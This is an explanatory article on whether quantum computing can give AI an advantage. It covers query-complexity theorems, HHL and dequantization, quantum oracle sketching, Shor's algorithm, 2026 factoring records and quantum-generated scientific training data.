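Four days after the proof appeared, Huffstutler, Miloschewsky and Podder (2026) published a much shorter one in *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework*. They had worked on the problem for four months with ChatGPT's help, but had lacked an ingredient like Turturean's inequality. They showed, for an equivalent version of the conjecture, that the number of classical queries grows at most as the sixth power of the number of quantum queries.

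Neither limit guarantees that the classical imitation is practical. If the quantum algorithm makes 10 queries, and ε and δ are both 0.1, Turturean's formula allows almost 10³⁵ classical queries. The true number may be far lower, and Turturean leaves open what the best possible exponents are. The theorem rules out exponential savings, but until someone lowers the exponents, it still allows very large ones.

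### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem covers most strings, but the strings that matter in practice may be among the exceptions. Shor's algorithm relies on a repeating pattern, which almost no random string has, so an exponential quantum advantage remains possible for problems with the right structure. Text, images and computer programs are also far from random, and the theorem leaves open whether quantum algorithms can exploit their structure.

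Questions with longer answers than yes or no are a second exception. *Proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture* describes a problem by Takashi Yamakawa and Mark Zhandry in which the computer must find a solution that meets certain conditions in a random table. A quantum computer can do this with a modest number of queries, but any classical computer needs exponentially many. The problem is artificial, but it shows that quantum computers can need exponentially fewer queries even when the data has no structure.

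The theorem also does not cover total running time, as Swayne (2026) points out in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*. A classical computer can read all 2,048 bits of an RSA-2048 number almost instantly, but would need millions of years to factor it with the best known method. The difficulty is in processing the bits once they have been read. Similarly, a short list of atoms and their positions may be enough to describe a molecule that would take a classical computer centuries to simulate.

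## Whether quantum computers help AI learn from ordinary data

Slow gates would matter less if a quantum computer could learn from ordinary data, such as text, photographs and sales records, in far fewer steps than a GPU. *Quantum algorithm for linear systems of equations* (Harrow, Hassidim and Lloyd, 2008) describes the best-known attempt, an algorithm usually called HHL. Fitting a simple model to data often means solving a large set of linear equations. A classical computer needs at least N steps to solve N equations in N unknowns, because writing down the answer takes N steps. Under the right conditions, the number of steps in HHL grows only with the logarithm of N, which is about 20 for a million equations and 40 for a trillion.

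### How HHL solves a set of equations

The equations have the form Ax = b, where the matrix A and the vector b are known and x is the solution. For example, the equations ¾x₁ + ¼x₂ = 1 and ¼x₁ + ¾x₂ = 0 have the solution x₁ = 1.5 and x₂ = −0.5.

HHL relies on the eigenvectors of A, the vectors that A stretches or shrinks without turning. The factor by which A scales an eigenvector is its eigenvalue. In the example, (1, 1) has eigenvalue 1 and (1, −1) has eigenvalue ½.

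1. The machine loads b into the amplitudes of some qubits. N numbers need only log₂N qubits, so one qubit with amplitudes (1, 0) is enough here.
2. A procedure called phase estimation splits b into eigenvectors and records each eigenvalue in extra qubits. In the example, b is half of (1, 1) plus half of (1, −1).
3. The machine rotates one more qubit so that its amplitude for 1 is larger where the eigenvalue is smaller. Here it is ½ for the first part and 1 for the second. This has the effect of dividing each part by its eigenvalue.
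4. The machine runs phase estimation backwards to erase the recorded eigenvalues.
5. It measures the qubit from step 3. If the result is 1, which has a probability of 62.5% in the example, the amplitudes of the remaining qubits are proportional to x. Otherwise it starts again.

In the example, measuring the answer returns "first unknown" 90% of the time and "second unknown" 10% of the time, in proportion to the squares of 1.5 and −0.5. A single run reveals neither number, and repeating this measurement doesn't reveal the minus sign.

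Harrow and colleagues proved that classical computers probably can't match HHL on every set of linear equations it solves efficiently. Any quantum computation, including Shor's algorithm, can be rewritten as such a set, so a classical algorithm that was equally fast on all of them could imitate any quantum computer. But the equations that encode Shor's algorithm are very different from those that come from sales records.

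### The fine print

Aaronson's *Quantum Machine Learning Algorithms*, published in Nature Physics as *Read the fine print* (2015), lists four conditions that the HHL algorithm has to meet for an exponential speedup.

| Condition | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|
| The machine can load b quickly | Loading a list of N numbers one by one takes N steps |
| It can apply A quickly, for example because most entries of A are zero | Each use of A takes too long |
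| The largest eigenvalue is not too many times larger than the smallest | The running time grows with this ratio, called the condition number |
| The user needs only a summary of x | Learning one particular entry generally takes about N runs |

The last condition alone rules out many uses. Even if each run for a trillion unknowns took a microsecond, finding one chosen entry would take about 12 days. Later algorithms depend less heavily on the condition number and the desired accuracy, as *Quantum Linear System Solvers* (2024) explains, but they still have to load the data and read out the answer.

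Some problems avoid the loading step because a short formula generates the data. In 2015, Aaronson knew of one fully worked-out application, a calculation of how smooth objects scatter radio waves. Its inventors checked all four conditions but could not rule out an equally fast classical method.

That doubt applies to machine learning as well. In 2013, Seth Lloyd and two colleagues proposed a quantum algorithm that decides which of two groups a new item resembles more, and they argued that it was exponentially faster than classical methods. Aaronson pointed out that simple ways of loading the data fail if a few entries are much larger than the rest. Otherwise, a classical computer can estimate the same similarity from a small random sample. For an error of ε, the quantum algorithm needs about 1/ε steps and the classical one about 1/ε², so at an error of 1% the quantum advantage is a factor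 of 100.

A quantum computer can gain an exponential advantage only if a superposition is easy to prepare but the matching probability distribution is hard to sample from classically. Aaronson's example was comparing one list of numbers with the Fourier transform of another. Each entry of a Fourier transform depends on the whole original list, so a classical computer learns very little from a few entries.

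### Training on a trillion examples

Spiropulu and Neven compare two formulas to support their hope that quantum computers could train AI in fewer steps. They estimate that classical training takes t × n² steps, where n is both the number of examples and roughly the number of parameters, and t is the number of passes through the data. A quantum algorithm proposed for certain wide and deep networks would take n + t × log n steps, including n steps to load the data once.

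One pass over a trillion examples would take 10²⁴ steps on a classical computer and 10¹² on a quantum one, a trillion times fewer. But *Quantum Deep Learning Still Needs a Quantum Leap* estimates that a quantum computer performs about 10¹³ times fewer operations than GPUs for the same money. If that ratio applied to every step, one pass would cost ten times as much on the quantum computer as on GPUs. Ten passes would cost the same on both, and a hundred would cost a tenth as much on the quantum computer.

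The formula also assumes a working QRAM, a proposed memory that a quantum computer could read in superposition. Nobody has built a large one. *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* (Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to make one, and both have serious drawbacks.

One memory design reads all the stored numbers in parallel and needs about as many extra qubits as there are numbers. Correcting errors in a trillion qubits might take about a trillion classical processors, which could probably solve the original problem themselves. Aaronson therefore counts a speedup as genuine only if the memory is passive, meaning it doesn't need a separate processor for each number.

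The other design uses few extra qubits but goes through the stored numbers one at a time. Each read of a trillion numbers takes about a trillion gates, or 12 days at a million gates a second. If each of the 40 steps in a training pass needed one read, the pass would take 15 months. At peak speed, 10,000 A100 GPUs could do the 10²⁴ classical steps in about six days.

Forty steps are also far too few to write out a trillion trained parameters. The result would be a quantum state. A user could get individual predictions from it, but not a finished model to copy onto GPUs.

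### How Tang matched a quantum algorithm

The most convincing early case for quantum machine learning was a recommendation system. According to *A brief history of quantum vs classical computational advantage* (2024), Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash presented it in March 2016, and Ewin Tang published a classical algorithm for the same task in July 2018.

The task starts with a huge table of how much each customer likes each product, with most entries unknown. If customers fall into a small number of types, a much simpler table can approximate the full one, and a good recommendation is a product with a high value in the customer's row. The quantum algorithm's running time grew only with the logarithm of the table's size, whereas the known classical methods had to go through at least a whole row.

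Kerenidis and Prakash had also worked out how to load the data, which most other proposals left open. They stored the squares of each customer's ratings in a tree of partial sums. For a customer with ratings of 1, 2, 2 and 4, the squares are 1, 4, 4 and 16. The next level holds 5 and 20, and the top holds 25. A quantum computer can use these sums to prepare a state whose amplitudes are proportional to the ratings.

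Tang (2018) noticed in *A quantum-inspired classical algorithm for recommendation systems* that a classical computer can use the same tree to pick products at random. Starting at the top, the computer goes right with probability 20/25 and then to the last product with probability 16/20, so it picks that product 64% of the time. Measuring the quantum state would give the same probabilities. With a million products, each pick takes about 20 steps.

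Such picks are enough for the whole task. The algorithm samples a small number of rows, finds the main patterns in them, estimates how strongly the customer fits each pattern, and uses more sampling to choose a product. It never reads a full row. Tang discovered the algorithm through a failed attempt to prove that no classical algorithm could do this.

Tang's first version was too slow for practical use. The proven upper limit on its running time grew with the twelfth power of the number of customer types, so ten types contributed a factor of a trillion. Both the quantum and the classical versions also assumed that the shop already knew a fixed share of all possible ratings, which Tang called impractical. The result still removed the exponential speedup. Tang proposed that when a quantum algorithm is given data in a form that makes quantum states easy to prepare, the classical algorithm it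 is compared with should be given data in a form that makes sampling easy.

Researchers then found similar classical algorithms for many other quantum methods, including versions of HHL for matrices with few important patterns. This work, called dequantization, leaves HHL's speedup intact for some problems whose matrices are mostly zeros, but those problems must still meet HHL's other conditions.

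### The gap that dequantization leaves

*The Quartic Gap Between Quantum and Dequantized Algorithms for Linear Algebra* (Chakrabarti, Herman and colleagues, 2026) settled how far dequantization can go for linear equations and several related tasks. The limit depends on a number ρ, which is larger when a matrix contains more patterns of similar strength. A matrix consisting of r equally strong patterns has ρ = √r.

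For a fixed accuracy and condition number, the quantum algorithm needs about ρ queries and the best classical one needs about ρ⁴. Chakrabarti and colleagues proved that no classical algorithm of this kind can do substantially better in the worst case. OpenAI's model GPT-6.1 Sol discovered the main result, and the researchers rewrote and checked the proofs.

A fourth-power gap could outweigh slow quantum gates, but the theorem counts only queries, not the work of building the data structures. If ρ is 100, the hard cases are tables of roughly 10,000 by 10,000 numbers. The classical computer has to read most of the 100 million entries, and a GPU can do that and solve the equations in about a second. The quantum computer needs only about 100 queries, but at a million gates a second, they would take nearly three hours with the memory design that goes through all the numbers in turn.

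The quantum advantage would grow with larger tables if fast quantum random access memory (QRAM) existed. For data with only a few strong patterns, both ρ and the advantage are small.

### Quantum neural networks

Quantum neural networks are more experimental than HHL and the recommendation algorithm, which come with proofs about their running time. They are circuits whose gates have adjustable angles. A classical computer changes the angles step by step to improve the circuit's predictions, much as it adjusts the parameters of an ordinary network.

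Each adjustment relies on the slope, which shows whether a small change to an angle makes the predictions better or worse. In many large quantum circuits, the slopes are almost zero nearly everywhere, a problem known as a barren plateau. If the typical slope halved with every two qubits added, it would be about 1/33,000,000 at 50 qubits. Because measurement results are random, it would then take about 10¹⁵ runs to tell whether the slope is positive or negative. At 1,000 runs a second, a single adjustment would take more than 30,000 years.

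Other circuits have slopes that are easy to measure, but they also have exponentially many poor solutions where training can get stuck. Researchers have found designs that avoid barren plateaus, but the features that make a circuit trainable may also make it easy to simulate on a classical computer. Zhao and colleagues describe an active debate about whether they always do.

Anschuetz and Gao show in *Arbitrary Polynomial Separations in Trainable Quantum Machine Learning* (January 2026) that a smaller advantage is still possible. They constructed quantum networks that can be trained efficiently and that need less memory for a certain sequence task than any classical neural network, including Transformers, the kind behind most language models. The classical memory needed can be any fixed power of the quantum memory. If it is the third power, a task that takes 100 units of quantum memory would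 take about a million units of classical memory.

The advantage comes from contextuality, which means that the result of measuring a quantum system can't be a fixed value independent of what else is measured. Anschuetz and Gao compare this to words whose meaning depends on context, and suggest that quantum networks might suit such ambiguous data. The idea is reasonable to test, but the proof is about a task designed to show the effect, and classical Transformers already handle most ambiguous words in ordinary language well.

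Experiments on more typical data have been disappointing. In *Better than classical?*, Bowles, Ahmed and Schuld (2024) tested twelve popular quantum models on 160 small datasets because so many papers had reported that quantum models outperformed classical ones. Ordinary classical models with standard settings systematically did better than the quantum models. Removing the entanglement from a quantum model often made it no worse, which suggests that its quantum features contributed little.

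The study had to use datasets small enough for simulated quantum circuits, so it can't show how the same models would perform on a large quantum computer. It does show that the earlier successes were weak evidence. A researcher who develops a quantum model usually also picks the dataset and the classical competitor, and may put more effort into tuning the new model.

### Learning from a stream of samples

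The most important positive result so far came in April 2026 from Zhao and colleagues at Caltech, Google, MIT and the company Oratomic, including Neven and Preskill. Their method, quantum oracle sketching, needs no QRAM. The quantum computer receives one piece of data at a time, uses it to change the qubits slightly, then discards it.

The simplest version uses a table of N entries, each 0 or 1. Many quantum algorithms need an operation that flips the sign of each amplitude whose table entry is 1, as the checking circuit in Grover's algorithm does. The machine builds this operation gradually from random entries.

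A sign flip rotates an amplitude by 180° in the complex plane. For a table with four entries and 400 samples, the machine rotates the matching amplitude by 1.8° whenever it receives an entry that contains a 1. Entries that contain a 0 cause no rotation. Each entry should come up about 100 times, so the rotations for an entry that contains a 1 add up to about 180°.

The total is not exact, because a given entry might come up 91 or 109 times instead of 100, which would put the angle off by about 16°. With 40,000 samples and rotations a hundred times smaller, a typical error would be 1.6°.

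The angle is about as likely to be too large as too small, so the errors mostly cancel when averaged over many runs. The remaining error grows with the square of the angle error, so taking a hundred times as many samples reduces the angle error tenfold and the final error a hundredfold. For a table with N entries, reaching a final error of ε takes about N/ε samples.

The error from random sampling in this method is only about N/M after M samples, because samples of different entries rotate different amplitudes and their errors don't build up. For small random operations in general, the error is about N²/M, which would require so many samples that no quantum advantage remained.

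A complete algorithm uses the sign-flip operation Q times, with new samples each time. Keeping the total error at ε limits each use to an error of ε/Q, which takes N × Q/ε samples per use and N × Q²/ε in total. With a million entries, 100 uses and an error of 10%, the algorithm needs 100 billion samples, so each entry comes up about 100,000 times. Zhao and colleagues proved that no method of this kind can use substantially fewer samples.

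The factor Q² makes the technique useless for plain Grover search. Searching a million entries takes about a thousand uses, so Q² is about a million. Multiplying that by the million entries gives at least a trillion samples, while a classical computer could find the right entry after a few million.

### Getting predictions out

Sketching solves the loading problem, but the answer is still in the amplitudes. For classification, the answer is a list of weights, one for each feature of the data. In film reviews, the features might be words, with positive weights for words like "wonderful" and negative weights for words like "boring". The computer multiplies each word's weight by how prominent the word is in the review and adds up the results. If the total is positive, it classifies the review as favourable.

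To get predictions without reading every weight, the quantum computer prepares the solution many times and measures it in randomly chosen ways. A classical computer stores the results, known as a classical shadow, and can later estimate many totals from them. Ordinary shadows can lose the sign of a total, and here the prediction depends only on that sign. Zhao and colleagues therefore make the solution interfere with a reference state, so that the measurements also reveal the sign.

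The resulting classical model is exponentially smaller than the full list of weights and needs no quantum computer to make predictions. This doesn't break Holevo's limit on how much information qubits can yield, because the model contains much less information than the full list. The model works for reviews that use relatively few of the possible words and aren't too close to the boundary between favourable and unfavourable.

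### What the theorems prove

Zhao and colleagues proved that quantum computers have a memory advantage in three tasks: estimating a property of the solution to a set of linear equations, classifying items, and finding the main direction in which items differ. In each task, the number of qubits needed grows only with a power of the logarithm of the problem size, while a classical machine that processes about as many samples needs memory that grows almost in proportion to the problem size.

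The reason is that a machine with little memory has to discard most of the data it processes. In the hard cases, each useful piece of information is spread over many samples, so a classical machine has to store the pieces until it can combine them. If a classical algorithm needs C queries for a task and a quantum one needs Q, then with the same number of samples the classical machine needs memory of at least about C/Q². For Grover search over N items, C is N and Q is √N, so the formula gives no advantage.

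The advantage is largest for an extended version of Forrelation. The basic problem is to tell whether one list of N numbers matches the Fourier transform of another, the kind of comparison Aaronson singled out in 2015. A quantum computer needs only a few queries, while a classical one needs about √N. The extended version links more than two lists through a chain of Fourier transforms, and a classical computer then needs almost N queries, while a quantum one still needs only a few. Neither gap conflicts with the Aaronson–Ambainis theorem, because random lists are rarely related in this way.

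The gap can become a gap in time if the data keep changing. Suppose customers' habits shift every month while the rule that separates satisfied from dissatisfied customers stays the same. A classical machine with too little memory can't finish combining the information from one month before the next begins. Zhao and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, the number of samples the classical machine needs grows faster than any fixed power of N, while the quantum machine needs only about N.

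These theorems do not rely on conjectures about the speed of classical computers, so they would hold even if someone found a fast classical method for factoring. But they apply to the hardest datasets of each kind, which Zhao and colleagues constructed from Forrelation. The quantum method works on any dataset that meets its conditions. Classical methods might still do well with little memory on film reviews or medical records, where the useful information may be much easier to find.

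A classical machine with enough memory for the whole dataset does not have this problem. Its running time grows at about the same rate as the quantum computer's, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the classical machine may be faster in practice because its gates are faster. A trillion four-byte numbers take up 4 terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive.

### Film reviews and blood cells

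Zhao and colleagues tested whether the memory advantage appears in real data, using film reviews from IMDb and measurements of gene activity in about 68,000 blood cells. They classified the reviews as positive or negative and the cells by type, and looked for the main direction of variation in each dataset.

The researchers did not use a quantum computer. Simulating the full circuits would have been too hard, so they solved the equations with ordinary software and relied on their proof that the quantum method would reach the same answer, given enough samples. They then calculated how many logical qubits the method would need. For a collection of 50,000 reviews with 100,000 different words, none of which occurs in more than 32,000 reviews, their formula gives 55 logical qubits.

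In every test, the quantum method needed fewer than 60 logical qubits. To perform equally well, the classical methods that process data as a stream had to store about 10,000 times as many numbers, and those that store the dataset needed about a million times as many.

These ratios compare qubits with numbers, which require very different amounts of hardware. Ten thousand to a million times 60 is 600,000 to 60 million numbers, or 2.4 to 240 megabytes, which any phone can hold. The quantum computer's 60 logical qubits would need about 114,000 physical qubits, at the 1,900 per logical qubit that Hoefler and colleagues assume. The tests compare memory requirements, but their datasets are far too small for anyone to need a quantum computer.

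The researchers looked hard for good classical competitors, testing several ways to compress the list of words and two newer methods that keep exact weights for the most informative words. The best of these improved accuracy by up to 7 percentage points at medium memory sizes but still needed thousands of stored numbers. But all the competitors were linear classifiers, which add up weighted features. Someone who wanted the most accurate classification of film reviews in 2026 would use a neural language model instead.

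The comparison also gave every method as many samples as it needed. Zhao and colleagues write that a naive estimate from their theorems gives "impractical sample counts" for real datasets. In one example, a simple way of reading the answer takes about 10⁸ times as many passes through the data as classical streaming methods, which finish within tens of passes. Even 10⁸ passes through 50,000 reviews would take 16 years at 10,000 reviews a second. The true number may be much lower, because a classifier can give the right label even if its weights are inaccurate. Finding out would require simulations of complete circuits.

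### Data too large to store

The method makes the most sense where data arrive faster than anyone can store them. Haimeng Zhao's Quantum Frontiers article about the work, *Unleashing the Advantage of Quantum AI*, gives the example of the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, which produces petabytes of data an hour. Researchers keep perhaps one event in 100,000. A quantum computer could in principle learn from all the events without storing any.

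The quantum computer would have to process the data as fast as it arrives, though. One petabyte an hour is about 280 billion bytes a second. A quantum computer that performed a million gates a second and took in one byte with each gate would be 280,000 times too slow. Many of the small rotations can be done in any order, so a larger machine might do many of them at once, but Zhao and colleagues leave the design of such a machine to future work.

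The same limit applies to the article's claim that 300 logical qubits could outperform a classical machine built from every atom in the observable universe. This claim is about memory, and Quantum Frontiers acknowledges that the quantum computer would also need a dataset of comparable size and enough time to process it.

*Practical Considerations for Processing Massive Classical Data via Quantum Oracle Sketching* (Markidis, 2026) examines what it would take to run the method on existing machines. The qubits have to keep their state while the data arrive, and each new sample has to control a computation already in progress. Most quantum computers available today instead accept a finished circuit, run it, and return the results.

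Markidis therefore tested an offline version, in which a classical computer collects the samples and builds the circuit in advance. The task was to recognise which of 32 artificial DNA sequences descended from the same parent. In a simulation without noise, 8,192 samples from the sequences' 16,288 short segments were enough to find a relative 99% of the time, so the method can give useful answers before processing all the data.

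The circuits were much less practical. A smaller test with eight sequences, nine qubits and 1,024 samples needed a circuit of about a million two-qubit gates, or roughly a thousand per sample. Changing one amplitude without affecting the others takes many gates because the change has to depend on the state of all nine qubits. Combining repeated samples reduced the total to 398,000 gates in the best case. At the error rate of Quantinuum's Helios, about 8 errors per 10,000 gates, that circuit would have more than 300 errors.

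A better compiler could shorten these circuits, and a fault-tolerant machine such as IBM's planned Starling could run circuits of this length. But the offline version loses the main benefit, a proven memory advantage, because a classical computer has to store the circuit's description.

### What is missing for language models

Each linear classifier in these theorems calculates one weighted sum, whereas a large language model's abilities come from training many layers together. According to Quantum Frontiers, the results "do not yet imply immediate utility" for large language models.

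Reading the output would be less of a problem than for HHL. A language model picks one token at a time at random, so a quantum state that gave each token with the right probability would need only one measurement per token. Loading the model is harder. With the memory design that goes through the stored numbers in turn, a single read of 100 billion parameters would take 28 hours at a million gates a second. Proposals for quantum Transformers usually count queries to the parameters and assume that each query is fast. Zhao and colleagues point out that once the resources needed for these queries are included, it is unclear whether most algorithms of this type keep a large advantage.

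Other researchers add a small quantum circuit to a classical language model and train it for a particular task, which is called fine-tuning. In 2025, a team at IonQ used this method to classify sentences as positive or negative. They reported accuracy up to about 3% higher than with classical layers of similar size. The comparison is narrow, because a somewhat larger classical layer would add almost no computation to running the model. The team also simulated the quantum circuits to get these results, so classical hardware was enough for the task.

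A convincing result would compare a complete system that uses a quantum computer with the best available GPU system, when both predict unseen text equally well. It would count the time to load the data, train every layer, correct errors and produce usable parameters or tokens. The closest so far is the estimate by Wolf and colleagues for quantum-enhanced training, which gives the quantum computer an advantage only for models with more than 10²⁰ parameters. A memory advantage would need separate proof, and nobody has shown that quantum oracle sketching, or any similar method, can train a deep network with less memory than a classical computer needs.

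## Whether some tasks are closed to classical AI

Quantum computers have yet to show a practical advantage at learning from text or photographs. The strongest candidates for tasks that classical AI can't do are factoring large numbers and predicting how quantum systems behave, in the sense that every known classical method would take far too long.

### How Shor's algorithm finds a hidden period

Shor's algorithm turns factoring into a search for a repeating pattern. To factor 21, for example, the computer can look for this pattern in the remainders from dividing powers of 2 by 21.

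| Exponent x | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder of 2ˣ | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 11 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The remainders repeat after six steps, so the period is 6. Because 2⁶ leaves a remainder of 1, 2⁶ − 1 is a multiple of 21. That multiple also equals (2³ − 1) × (2³ + 1), or 7 × 9. The largest number that divides both 21 and 7 is 7, and the largest that divides both 21 and 9 is 3, so the two factors are 7 and 3. Some starting numbers don't work, but for a product of two odd primes at least half of them do.

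A classical computer can do all of this quickly except find the period. For a 2,048-bit number, the period can have more than 600 digits, and the remainders look random until they repeat. A quantum computer finds it as follows:

1. The machine puts nine qubits into an equal superposition of all exponents from 0 to 511.
2. It computes the remainder of 2ˣ in a second set of qubits and measures them. If the result is 8, only the exponents 3, 9, 15, 21 and so on remain in the superposition, each 6 apart. Measuring the exponent now would give one of these at random. Repeating the run would not help much, because the remainder, and with it the starting point of the list, would usually be different.
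3. The machine instead applies a quantum Fourier transform. Each remaining exponent x contributes to the amplitude of every possible outcome y, rotated by x × y/512 of a full turn.
4. If y × 6/512 is close to a whole number, the contributions point in nearly the same direction and add up. Otherwise they mostly cancel. A measurement therefore probably gives 0, 85, 171, 256, 341 or 427, the whole numbers closest to multiples of 512/6. The starting point of the list has no effect on these probabilities.
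5. A classical computer looks for a simple fraction close to y/512. An outcome of 85 gives 1/6 and so the right period. An outcome of 171 gives 1/3, but 2³ leaves a remainder of 8 instead of 1, so the machine tries again.

In the standard version of Shor's algorithm, the number of gates grows roughly with the cube of the length of the number being factored, so a number twice as long needs about eight times as many gates. Quantum computers have so far factored only very small numbers with the algorithm. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks attacks on the RSA encryption standard, gives 21 as the largest, while *Cryptopocalypse* (Recht, 2026) gives 15.

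### Why training is not expected to help

Spiropulu and Neven expect AI without a quantum computer to fail at factoring, because people have searched for about fifty years without finding an efficient classical method. They include factoring among the tasks for which it is impractical to get enough training data and run the trained model.

Examples of factoring are easy to make, though. A computer can generate any number of solved problems by multiplying pairs of primes. But one example reveals very little about the next. The number 8,051 is 83 × 97, while 8,049 is 3 × 2,683 and 8,053 is prime. A model that has learned to recognise cats can use what a new photograph has in common with old ones, but nobody has found a similarity between numbers that reveals their large prime factors.

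A neural network is also a classical algorithm, and so is the procedure that trains it, however much data and however many GPUs it uses. If a company could train a network to factor 2,048-bit numbers at a reasonable cost, the training run and the finished network would together be the fast classical method that mathematicians have failed to find.

A classical AI could still discover a fast classical method for factoring by doing mathematics. Classical machines could then factor quickly with or without AI. The claim that AI needs a quantum computer for factoring therefore depends on the assumption that no such method exists.

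### The factoring records of September 2026

The fastest known classical method for factoring large numbers of this kind is the number field sieve. For a number N, its running time grows roughly as e raised to the power 1.92 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3), where ln is the natural logarithm. The running time grows more slowly than the exponential that Spiropulu and Neven describe, but faster than any fixed power of the number of digits in N.

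The previous record was RSA-250, an 829-bit number factored in February 2020. *RSA-250 Factored* (2020) reports that the computation would have taken one processor core about 2,700 years. On 3 September 2026, Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored the 862-bit RSA-260, according to PrimePages' *50286...78379 (130-digits)* (2026). Sixteen days later, in *RSA-896*, Weis (2026) announced the factors of an 896-bit number and wrote that he had found them with Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

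Reports disagree about how much AI contributed to Lu's record. The Slovak report *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* credits GPUs and AI agents, whereas Scientific American reported that Lu had apparently used no AI but noted conflicting reports about Devin, Cognition's own agent. Claude's part in the later record is clearer. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) explains that Claude helped coordinate the computing capacity but did not discover a new algorithm. *Is RSA broken?* also attributes the records to faster engineering, specifically GPU versions of the number field sieve.

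*Is RSA broken?* estimates that RSA-2048 is about 35 billion times harder to factor than an 896-bit number, although the smaller number is 44% as long. A cluster that could factor the 896-bit number in one day would need about 96 million years for RSA-2048. By the same formula, the 896-bit number was only about seven times harder to factor than the number factored for the 2020 record.

The records show that AI can help people run a known method on more hardware. They give no sign that the work of factoring a number now grows more slowly with its length, and it would have to before a classical machine could factor RSA-2048.

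### An assumption that could fail

Nobody has proved that factoring is hard for classical computers. In *Some background on the possibility of an impending cryptographic disaster*, benwr (2026) writes that mathematicians have proved basically no problems to be easy to pose and hard to solve in the way that cryptography requires. Anyone can check a factorisation by multiplying, so a proof that factoring is hard would also settle P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

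Fifty years of failure is reasonable but not conclusive evidence. For decades nobody found a method for 3-SAT whose running time grows more slowly than exponentially, but AI systems found one in October 2026. The method is not known to be efficient, so it does not settle P versus NP. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not say which systems were affected.

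In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda (2026) infers from the advisory that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people believed. In a passage quoted by Tsai (2026) in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, he adds that the attack must be classical, because a new quantum algorithm would not be a serious threat without much better quantum hardware.

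If he is right, an AI on classical chips has found at least a partial shortcut to breaking elliptic-curve encryption, the other standard use of Shor's algorithm. Factoring could be next, although the evidence on RSA is mixed. Valsorda thinks RSA might be safe for now, and Wang (2026), citing the Financial Times, writes in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* that the discovery does not affect it. But Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who was briefed on the matter, advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is at risk. As of 25 November, The Defiant's *Aaronson Qualifies Unverified AI Factoring Rumors* (2026) had found no public confirmation that either AI company had a fast factoring method.

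The list of tasks that favour quantum computers can also grow. *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) describes a quantum algorithm, discovered by Anthropic's AI, for certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Experts had believed these problems were hard even for quantum computers, and some newer encryption methods rely on their difficulty. The algorithm's running time grows only slightly faster than a fixed power of the problem size, but it includes constants so large that the algorithm would be impractical even on a large quantum computer. Aaronson notes that such constants often improve.

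### Why random samples give an AI nothing to predict

Physics may be a better place to look for tasks closed to classical AI, because nature follows quantum mechanics. In *Can AI Predict the Quantum Universe?*, the theorist Robbie King asks which quantum phenomena a classical AI could never learn to predict, and first rules out the most famous candidate.

In 2024, a Google chip took minutes to draw samples from a highly entangled state. King estimates that a classical computer would need 10²⁵ years for the same task. Each sample is a string of 0s and 1s, and running the same circuit again produces a list of strings that appears unrelated to the first. A scientific prediction must be something an experiment can confirm or refute, and King argues that a featureless list contains nothing of this kind. An AI that can't produce such samples therefore isn't missing a pattern.

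This holds only for samples without visible features. Scientists often use random sampling to estimate an average, such as the energy of a material at a given temperature. Two machines should agree on that average even though their samples differ. If the average is hard to compute classically, King counts the task as computing a value, which an AI could get right or wrong.

### Chemistry learned from quantum-generated data

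Many values in chemistry and materials science are too hard to compute with today's classical methods. One of King's examples is the electronic structure of FeMoco, a cluster of metal atoms that helps bacteria turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia. Another is whether a simple model of electrons on a grid can become a superconductor.

A classical AI might still learn to predict such values. King suggests that the main obstacle may be a lack of training data. Quantum computers could supply this data where laboratory experiments are too slow, difficult or unreliable. The AI would need a quantum computer only during training.

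This works best when the system has few adjustable parameters and its properties change smoothly. Suppose a molecule's energy depends on one bond length. A quantum computer could calculate the energy at 20 lengths, and a classical model could fill in the values between them. A full grid with 20 values per parameter would have 8,000 points for three parameters, which is still manageable, but about 10³⁹ for 30. Good learning methods don't need a full grid, but the example shows why King looks for tasks closed to classical AI among systems whose number of parameters grows with their size.

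He also argues that a single molecule can't be a hard problem in the formal sense, because solving one fixed case takes a fixed amount of work. That is true, but the fixed amount may be far more than any classical computer could manage. If FeMoco is such a case, a classical AI would need either good data about similar molecules or a quantum computer's answer for FeMoco itself.

### Protein structures and fusion fuel

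AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, is the best evidence that AI can model molecules without quantum computers. The forces that fold a protein come from quantum mechanics, and a full quantum simulation of folding is infeasible on a classical machine. AlphaFold runs on classical chips and, instead of simulating the folding, learned from the Protein Data Bank, where scientists had collected measured structures for fifty years. Those structures already reflected the effects of the quantum forces, so AlphaFold didn't have to compute them.

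Spiropulu and Neven accept this success but point out that such collections are rare in the life sciences. There is much less data on proteins attached to a cell membrane or to another molecule, partly because magnetic resonance, an important way of measuring molecular structure, often fails on them. They hope quantum computers will make more complicated magnetic signals usable. The nuclei in a protein act like tiny magnets that influence each other, and their joint motion depends on the distances between atoms. A classical computer may be unable to work out those distances from the signal.

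Researchers at Google and the University of California, Berkeley, tested the idea on small organic molecules. For toluene, a common solvent, they estimated the distance between two hydrogen atoms about as accurately as existing methods. This shows that the signal contains useful information, but not yet that a quantum computer can determine a protein structure that classical methods can't.

Spiropulu and Neven's fusion example makes a stronger case for quantum-generated data. In one type of fusion experiment, lasers compress a fuel pellet until it ignites. Designers need to know how quickly the hot, dense fuel slows the fast helium nuclei the reaction produces. The relevant conditions resemble those in Jupiter's core and last for a billionth of a second or less. They estimate that recreating these conditions long enough to get one second of data would cost hundreds of trillions of dollars.

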